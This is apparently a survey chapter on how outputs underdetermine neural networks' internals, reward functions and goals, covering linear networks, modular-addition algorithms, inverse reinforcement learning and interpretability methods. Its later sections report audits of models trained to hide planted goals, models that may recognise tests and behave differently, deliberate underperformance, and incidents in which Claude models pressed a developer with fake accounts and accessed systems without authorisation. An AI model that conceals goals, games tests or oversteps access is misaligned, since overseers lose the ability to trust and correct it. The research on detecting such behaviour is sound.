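In some networks even complete outputs leave the internals largely undetermined. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function such as ReLU. For an input x, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is

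ŷ = W₂W₁x

Any invertible matrix Q can cancel out between the two layers, like the matrix A in an attention head. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but changes the hidden activations from h to Qh.

Suppose a network returns its two-number input unchanged. If W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden patterns at right angles. Now let Q have the rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The hidden patterns become (1, 0) and (10, 1), which are only about 6 degrees apart, and the second layer undoes the change. Someone comparing the hidden patterns might conclude that the original network represents the two inputs as unrelated and the altered one represents them as almost the same, though both networks give the same output for every input.

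Neuroscientists and AI researchers often make such comparisons with a table showing how similar the hidden patterns are for each pair of inputs. Braun and colleagues divided the weight settings that best fit the training data into four overlapping classes and asked what each class implies for this table. Below, X contains the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities between hidden patterns |
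|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Determined by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Determined by the training data |

General solutions can differ in their outputs for kinds of input that were not in the training data. Least-squares solutions all compute the same function, but their hidden patterns can still take almost any form. In a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant. In the two minimum-norm classes, the patterns can only rotate or reflect together, which leaves the similarities between them unchanged. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific.

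They then asked which practical advantages would force a network to have task-specific representations. Good performance on a second dataset does not, because it constrains only the product W₂W₁. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. If the noise has variance σ², the expected error is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant

This also depends only on the product, so every least-squares solution is equally robust.

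Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise and P training examples, the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/(2P) + a constant

Only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimise it, so robustness to weight noise does force task-specific representations. In the two-input example, the sum in brackets is 4 for the identity matrices and 204 after the change by Q. The altered network relies on large numbers cancelling in its second layer, so a small error in a weight can change the output greatly.

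This could explain why different networks, or different brains, develop similar representations. But robustness to weight noise is an additional requirement, and we can't infer from a network's outputs that it meets it. Ordinary training can favour small weights, and a penalty on weight size favours the minimum-weight-norm class, much as Tikhonov regularisation favours one set of aquifer properties among the many that fit the data.

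The result also affects how researchers compare networks. They often use linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, and take accurate predictions as a sign that both process information similarly. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, accuracy depended mainly on the class of solution and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

ReLU units rule out most choices of Q, but redundant units and unused inputs still leave room to change the hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same, though the scores behind the labels changed.

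A stricter test used changes that kept every score the same, such as duplicating units or adding units with no outgoing weight. The altered networks were as accurate as the originals, but their test error rose faster when noise was added to the weights.

### Networks that draw the same picture

Kumar and colleagues compared networks that had reached the same output through different histories, whereas Braun and colleagues constructed their alternatives deliberately. Kumar and colleagues took their examples from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from sets of 15. Each picture was the complete output of a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and connections of the chosen networks to produce the next set.

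Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that produced an image of a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout from random weights, using gradient descent, the usual training method, to match the skull's colour at all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' images looked identical.

Each input is a pixel position, so a hidden unit's activations across all positions also form a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetrical in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they were an irregular patchwork, and the skull's symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the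 picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

As the Q in linear networks shows, an orderly representation can look disorderly in other coordinates, so the trained network's apparent disorder might come from the choice of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew its activations along the directions in which they varied most, but this made them only slightly more regular. They also changed weights in random directions, and the trained network's picture still became distorted while the evolved network's changed in orderly ways. They could not try every set of coordinates, and they judged order largely by eye, but the contrast does not seem to depend on one choice of coordinates.

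These networks do not contradict the uniqueness theorems, because their outputs matched closely but not exactly, and only on a grid of pixels, and because the layout allowed redundant units.

Lehman and Stanley showed that the internal difference affects later learning. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of their inputs, first towards a new target and then back to the original. In one test, the networks initially computed |x|, and the target's slope went from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. The retraining examples included only positive inputs. When the slope changed in small steps, a hand-built network that treated positive and negative inputs alike stayed accurate on negative inputs, while networks trained by gradient descent deteriorated much faster. The hand-built network lost its advantage when the new target was an unrelated sawtooth function.

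The evolved picture networks also forgot less than the trained ones in four tasks that suited their structure. Both kinds deteriorated badly when the task was to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull.

Gradient descent can produce more regular internals if the training objective rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the hidden activations of a picture-drawing network, and penalised the first network for activations that were hard to compress. Networks trained with and without the penalty drew nearly identical butterflies, but the penalty made the hidden patterns more regular.

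Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have disorderly internals, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3 answered correctly in all three trials when asked to add up pencils, pens and erasers, but incorrectly in all three when asked to add the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues note that it may have acquired one general mechanism for adding, or it may have separate mechanisms that each cover more cases, and correct answers alone do not show which.

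### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported two different algorithms in networks trained on the same arithmetic task. The networks added two numbers, each from 0 to 58, and returned the remainder after division by 59, as a clock does with 12. There are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check every answer.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 360°/59. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. It then gives each possible answer c the score

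cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The direction of this midpoint from the centre indicates the sum, and the network can extract it with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock face, the correct answer's score is 1 when a and b are equal, 0.71 when they are three hours apart and 0 when they are opposite, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which gives no direction. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

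The two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely differed in their attention layers. One had ordinary attention, and its scores showed little of the dependence on a − b that marks the Pizza algorithm. The other had attention fixed at a constant value. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Between these two extremes, networks shifted from Pizza to Clock as the amount of attention increased. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles.

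Someone who recorded only the final answers, even for all 3,481 sums, could not tell a perfect Clock network from a perfect Pizza network. An observer can use the scores to distinguish the two algorithms, so whether the mechanism is identifiable depends on which outputs the observer can see.

Later work disputes that the networks used different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed groups of units in hundreds of trained networks. A typical first-layer unit received the total

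cos(2πfa/59 + φ) + cos(2πfb/59 + φ′)

where f is the spacing of the circle and φ and φ′ are constants that training sets. They proved that if φ and φ′ are equal in every unit of a group, the group encodes only the sum of the two positions, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the constants are unrelated, the group encodes both positions separately.

The two constants were nearly always close to equal in networks with either kind of attention. The same was true of the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock algorithm, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

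*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one procedure in both kinds of network. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network combines the groups to find the candidate they share.

The newer evidence casts serious doubt on the Clock account of the first layer. Whether all these networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks given the two numbers side by side encoded both positions separately, but still count these networks as using the same general method. Both groups of researchers had access to every weight, so they didn't disagree because the internals were hidden.

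### One rhythm from many nerve circuits

Neuroscientists have found similar variety in models of nerve circuits. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths in a three-cell model. About 450,000 of these, roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm whose features all fell within the range measured in real animals. Combinations with almost indistinguishable rhythms could have very different connection strengths.

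The procedure resembles Beven's GLUE, with limits set by measurements from animals. As with aquifer models, circuits that behaved alike under normal conditions did not always behave alike under new ones. When Marder's laboratory later warmed the corresponding circuits from crabs, the rhythms broke down at high temperatures in ways that differed between animals.

### When outputs constrain representations

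Some results show that outputs can reveal a good deal about a network's representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a large family of models that turn a final representation into probabilities. Let f(x) be the representation of an input x and g(y) a list of weights for the possible answer y. The model's score for y is f(x)·g(y), and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the score. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and a reference answer y₀ is therefore

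f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Choose as many answers y as f has entries, and collect the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then L f(x) = L′ f′(x) for every input. If L and L′ are invertible, this gives

f′(x) = (L′)⁻¹L f(x)

One fixed matrix therefore converts every representation in the first model into the corresponding one in the second. In 2024 Emanuele Marconato and colleagues extended this type of result to models that predict the next token. They proved that, under suitable conditions, if certain linear relationships between representations hold in one model, they hold in every model with the same output probabilities.

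These theorems rule out many differences, but the fixed matrix leaves the same kind of freedom as Q in the linear network. The outputs do not determine which inputs have similar representations when similarity is measured by the angle between representations. The theorems also cover only the final representation, not the steps that produce it.

Nearly equal output probabilities guarantee much less about two models' representations than equal ones do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. Suppose two models classify three inputs as A or B. Each represents an input by one number, f, and computes the probability of A as 1/(1 + e^(−10f)). One represents the three inputs as −1, 1 and 2, and the other as −1, 2 and 1. Their probabilities differ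 by less than 0.0001 on every input, although they represent the second and third inputs differently.

No single multiplier converts one set of numbers into the other, but the probabilities differ by less than 0.00005. Both models are almost certain of every answer, so large differences in f barely affect the output. Exact probabilities would reveal those differences, so the non-uniqueness is practical.

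Trained models may nevertheless develop similar representations because they learn from similar data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. They compared which inputs each model represents as close neighbours. More capable vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement between language and vision models was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong.

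In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks even when their internals are not really similar. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours. Such similarity would narrow the range of internals that people should expect training to produce, but other networks with the same outputs could still exist.

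A network's outputs can also carry unnoticed information about its internals. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that contained other text and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

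A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change d. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian of outputs with respect to weights. One small training step of size η towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The product of this change with d is

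d·(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, unless d lies in the null space for those inputs. If d came from training the teacher on some other task, the student will usually improve at that task too.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that classified digits. They gave the teacher three extra outputs unrelated to the classification, and trained the student to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified more than half of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights did not gain this ability, because its Jacobian was different and training on the same outputs did not move its weights towards the teacher's.

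## Inferring a system's goals from what it does

People often explain a system's behaviour by a goal instead of a mechanism, and use the goal to predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tried. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference precise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns points to every step, and a program learns to take the actions that earn the most points. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the actions.

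### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can enter the store room and, one step later, deliver a parcel for 10 points, or go straight to its charger for 5. Either choice ends the task. Points lose a tenth of their value for each step of delay (a discount factor γ of 0.9), so the parcel is worth 9 points at the start. A robot that maximises its points delivers the parcel.

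An observer who sees only this choice cannot recover the 10 and the 5. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because if nothing earns points, no action is better than any other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper, points out that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still fit even if the observer required the observed behaviour to be strictly better than every alternative. For the robot, 0.0010 and 0.0005 points lead to the same choice as 10 and 5.

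In 1999 Ng and colleagues described a larger family of changes, called potential shaping, that never alters which behaviour is optimal. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the task. The reward for moving from s to s′ by action a then becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole course of action, almost all the added terms cancel. Each state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The scores of all courses of action from that state therefore change by the same number of points, so their ranking stays the same.

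If Φ is 10 for the store room and zero elsewhere, the robot earns 9 points for entering the store room and nothing for the delivery. It now loses 1 point for each step it waits in the store room and 10 for going back to the hall, so it still delivers the parcel at once. Someone who recovered this reward function, however, might conclude that the robot's goal is to be in the store room.

Optimal behaviour leaves even more undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave the full set of reward functions that share the same optimal actions. Choose any value Ψ(s) for each state, again with zero where the task ends, and then any rewards for which

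E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and only for those. E stands for the average over the states to which the action may lead. The inequality allows the other actions to be worse by any amount. The charger could be worth 8.9 points or −1,000, and the robot would go to the store room in either case.

### What other kinds of data add

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than a perfect one. A common model, noisy rationality, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

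P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the values of the two options and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. If β is 1, a robot that can earn 9 points from the parcel or 5 from the charger goes to the charger 1.8 per cent of the time. If the charger is worth 8 points, it goes there 27 per cent of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the difference in value from the frequency of mistakes.

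Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined, even when the data is unlimited. The comparisons in the table come from a person who judges which of two courses of action earned more reward, and whose mistakes follow the same formula.

| Data | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Every change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational choices in every state | Potential shaping, and rewards for individual outcomes if their average stays the same |
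| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of courses of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

These results assume that the observer knows β and has the right model of how people or agents choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely fit such a model.

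An ambiguity in the reward function, like one in a network's weights, matters only if it changes the answer to the question at hand. To make a second robot do the same task in the same building, a designer can use any reward function with the same optimal behaviour, and most kinds of data are enough to find one. In a different building, that reward function may lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a door leads equally often to two rooms. Rewards of 4 and 6 for the two rooms average 5, and so do rewards of −90 and 100, so we cannot tell the two pairs apart from noisily rational choices in this building. If a door in the new building leads to the first room nine times out of ten, the averages become 4.2 and −71.

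Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in two environments, reward functions that fit the agent's choices in the first can give that action any average reward in the second. The result assumes that rewards can vary with the state an action leads to. Observing the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, much as pumping several wells in turn does for an aquifer.

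### Unknown rewards and unknown rationality

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people make systematic mistakes that nobody can fully describe. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Behaviour results from a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the agent's biases. The policy, a rule for what the agent does in each state, is π = p(R).
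2. The observer knows the whole policy but sees neither p nor R.
3. Every reward function fits the policy with some planner. One such planner ignores the rewards and always follows π.
4. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, so do their opposites. The opposite planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives π again.
5. Preferring simple explanations does not exclude these alternatives, because they take few extra instructions to describe.
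6. The explanation that people would call reasonable is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

In the fourth step, one person wants tea and reliably gets what they want, while another wants to avoid tea and reliably gets the opposite of what they want. Both drink tea. They would also make the same choices in every other situation, so watching them for longer would not reveal which one wants tea.

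Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner p and a reward function R by the length of the shortest program that produces both. If the pair fits the agent's behaviour, applying p to R gives the agent's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into a different pair that also fits, such as a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. This second pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one that fits, though it explains nothing about the agent.

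Under the formula for noisy choices, if an agent chooses A 73 per cent of the time, β(R_A − R_B) is 1. The difference in value could be 1 with β = 1, or 2 with β = 0.5. It could also be −1 with β = −1, which describes an agent that prefers B but usually chooses A. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value, just as steady heads with no known flow determine only the ratio of recharge to transmissivity.

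Hydrogeologists can rule out reversing the signs of both properties because transmissivity cannot be negative, and they can find the scale by measuring a flow. When we infer goals from choices, however, no physical law makes β positive, and observing another choice gives only another product of the same two unknowns.

### Objections and ways to break the tie

The claim about simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest description. Their result applies to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code, a mild requirement that ordinary programming languages meet.

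The sixth step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would need to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", which nobody has. Even if the conjecture is false, the opposite pair is still about as simple as the intended one.

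Giving the observer the whole policy also removes one of the main reasons to infer a goal, which is to predict new behaviour. With limited data, new situations can rule out some explanations. If the robot goes to its charger, it may value the parcel at less than 5.56 points, or it may value it at 10 but consider only the next step. If someone moves the parcel into the hall so that delivery takes one step, a short-sighted robot will deliver it, while a robot that values the parcel at less than 5.56 points will deliver it only if that value is above 5. But no rearrangement can distinguish either explanation from its opposite.

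An assumption about the system's rationality can narrow the range of possible goals. Assuming that β is positive excludes the opposite pair in the choice between A and B, and assuming full noisy rationality with a known β leaves only the smaller ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too. An observer who assumed that the short-sighted robot was rational would conclude that it valued its charger more than the delivery.

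Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include a view of what counts as acting well. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Asking people what they want still requires these assumptions, because an answer is also an action, and the observer has to assume that it is sincere. For an AI model, developers also have evidence that the argument leaves out, including the training data and the model's internals.

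### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model to test whether people can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score models' answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send inputs and read outputs. No team had the weights without the training data, so the exercise does not show which kind of access made the difference.

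Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about laws to regulate AI. Half the copies learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit its behaviour, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

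With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools also used only the audited model's inputs and outputs, but had a second model write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with a tool that had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, and to 53.2 per cent with one that had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

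Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but this often led the model to report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

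The results also varied between behaviours. In the easiest group, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with one tool for reading activations, in 14 with another, and in 15 with a tool that had no access to the internals. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and to treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped to find it. But when the audited model wrote users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training in concealment.

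Other benchmarks suggest that access to internals is most useful when a model's statements are unhelpful. *Pando* (2026) controlled whether models explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. Questioning the model worked at least as well as every method that used its internals when the explanations were truthful, but methods that trace which parts of an input affect the answer did better when explanations were false or missing. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits without internal access tended to succeed more often when the model mentioned its planted bias more often, a strong correlation (0.79). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model that described another model's activations matched or beat the best methods without internal access on two of three tasks in which the other model was concealing information.

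*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that more access improved audits only marginally overall. In detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from access to the last hidden layer. Access to hidden activations did not seem to help with data unlike the training examples, perhaps because the detectors specialised in the kind of deception they were trained on.

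These success rates do not apply directly to audits of ordinary models. The AuditBench agent could assume that a behaviour had been planted, whereas a real auditor must also be able to conclude that there is none. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that researchers plant behaviours with narrow training, and that it is unclear whether tools which find these would also find behaviours that arise naturally. The benchmark also tested for behaviours rather than goals. Finding that a model flatters its users would not show whether it has a goal of pleasing them or has only learned a habit.

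### Behaviour in tests and in use

A correct account of what a model does in tests may not describe what it does in use. Tests cover a limited range of situations, and predictions outside the conditions of calibration can fail for neural networks as well as aquifers. Unlike an aquifer, a language model can also detect signs of a test in its input and respond differently to them.

A model that misbehaves whenever it takes a situation to be real, but recognises every test, will pass any number of tests, so its results will match those of a harmless model. If it recognises only 99 per cent of tests, its chance of passing 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, so a perfect record is strong evidence against this kind of misbehaviour. But if it misbehaves in only one in a hundred of the tests it fails to recognise, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000. More realistic tests therefore provide more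 evidence, but they can still miss rare misbehaviour.

Training can also improve a model's test results without changing its goal as intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game alignment tests, which measure whether models act as their developers intend.

A 2026 dispute shows the problem in practice. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found this model the most aggressive of those they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations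 predict good behaviour in tests, but only better training gives a reason to expect it elsewhere.

Bad behaviour in a test can also be ambiguous, because actions depend on both beliefs and goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions and one that did not care whether its targets were real could have taken the same actions. A further test could separate these explanations by giving the model clear evidence that the targets are real and seeing whether it stops.

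*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the configuration error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later retreated from that statement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claimed, among other things, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unknown to the company, was very unlikely. Anthropic based this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how it had trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged how much such evidence could support.

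The report treats each of the four kinds of evidence as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four would not all fail for the same reason. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of tests more often than it believes. If this was also true of earlier models, their good record and the current models' good results could be misleading for the same reason. The conclusion would then be too strong, as when a calibration counts two wells affected by one missing feature as independent evidence.

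In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

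The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

Behaviour is better evidence of a model's capabilities than of its alignment, to use METR's distinction. If a model completes a task, it is able to do so. If it fails repeatedly despite serious attempts to make it succeed, it probably cannot. Good conduct is weaker evidence of a model's goals, because models with different goals may all have reason to behave well in a test.

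The evidence about capabilities also depends on the assumption that the model isn't failing on purpose. Anthropic's report therefore argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. As models become more capable, their limitations provide less reassurance, so the case for safety has to depend more on evidence about their goals.

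## Whether access to a network's internals gives a unique explanation

A model's behaviour leaves much about its goals undetermined, so researchers also look for evidence inside the model. Hydrogeologists can examine an aquifer directly only where someone has drilled, but an AI developer can read every weight, record every activation and overwrite any of them while the model runs. The developer therefore does not need to infer the weights from the outputs.

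The developer still lacks an explanation of what the weights do together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler algorithm that a person can follow, and for where in the network its steps happen. Much of this work aims to make AI safer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that tests of behaviour may miss deception, but also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals are good enough to detect what those tests miss.

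The dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms showed that people who have all of a network's weights can still disagree about its algorithm. This can happen if more than one explanation passes the usual tests.

### Finding a circuit

Researchers often begin by finding the part of the network responsible for a behaviour, called a circuit, and then work out what each piece of it does. Suppose a language model completes "Anna and Ben were at the door, and Ben gave the key to" with "Anna". Most search methods build on activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

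1. Run the model on the sentence and store every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence that lacks the information needed for the answer. Replacing the second "Ben" with a third name would do this.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run.

If the output barely changes, the search program drops that component and tries the next. Some programs test single connections between components instead. The parts that remain form the circuit. Researchers test this circuit by disabling the rest of the network and seeing whether the answers stay the same. They then interpret its components, for example by finding the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

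### Testing a proposed algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. A small example shows how this works. The network below takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The hidden units compute

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂, and we read any output above 0.5 as 1.

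| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One possible algorithm computes OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both inputs are 1), and returns 1 if OR is true and AND is false. We might propose that h₁ represents OR, with any value of 1 or more meaning true, and that h₂ represents AND.

An interchange intervention tests this proposal by making the same change to the algorithm and to the network:

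1. Choose a base input, say (1, 0), and a source input, say (1, 1).
2. Run the algorithm on the source input. AND is true.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but force AND to be true. It now returns 0.
4. Run the network on the source input and record h₂, which is 1.
5. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite h₂ with 1. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0.

The algorithm and the network agree. Researchers repeat the test with other pairs of inputs and with each intermediate step of the algorithm. The share of tests in which the two agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In this example it is 100 per cent, so the algorithm is causally aligned with the network.

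These tests can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. For example, a second algorithm might return 1 if exactly one of OR and AND is true. It agrees with the first algorithm on ordinary inputs, because AND is never true when OR is false. But if we run the network on (1, 1) and overwrite h₁ with its value for (0, 0), we get h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and the output is −2, which we read as 0. The first algorithm also returns 0 here, but the second returns 1.

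### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether either approach leads to a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could try every possibility instead of searching for one that works.

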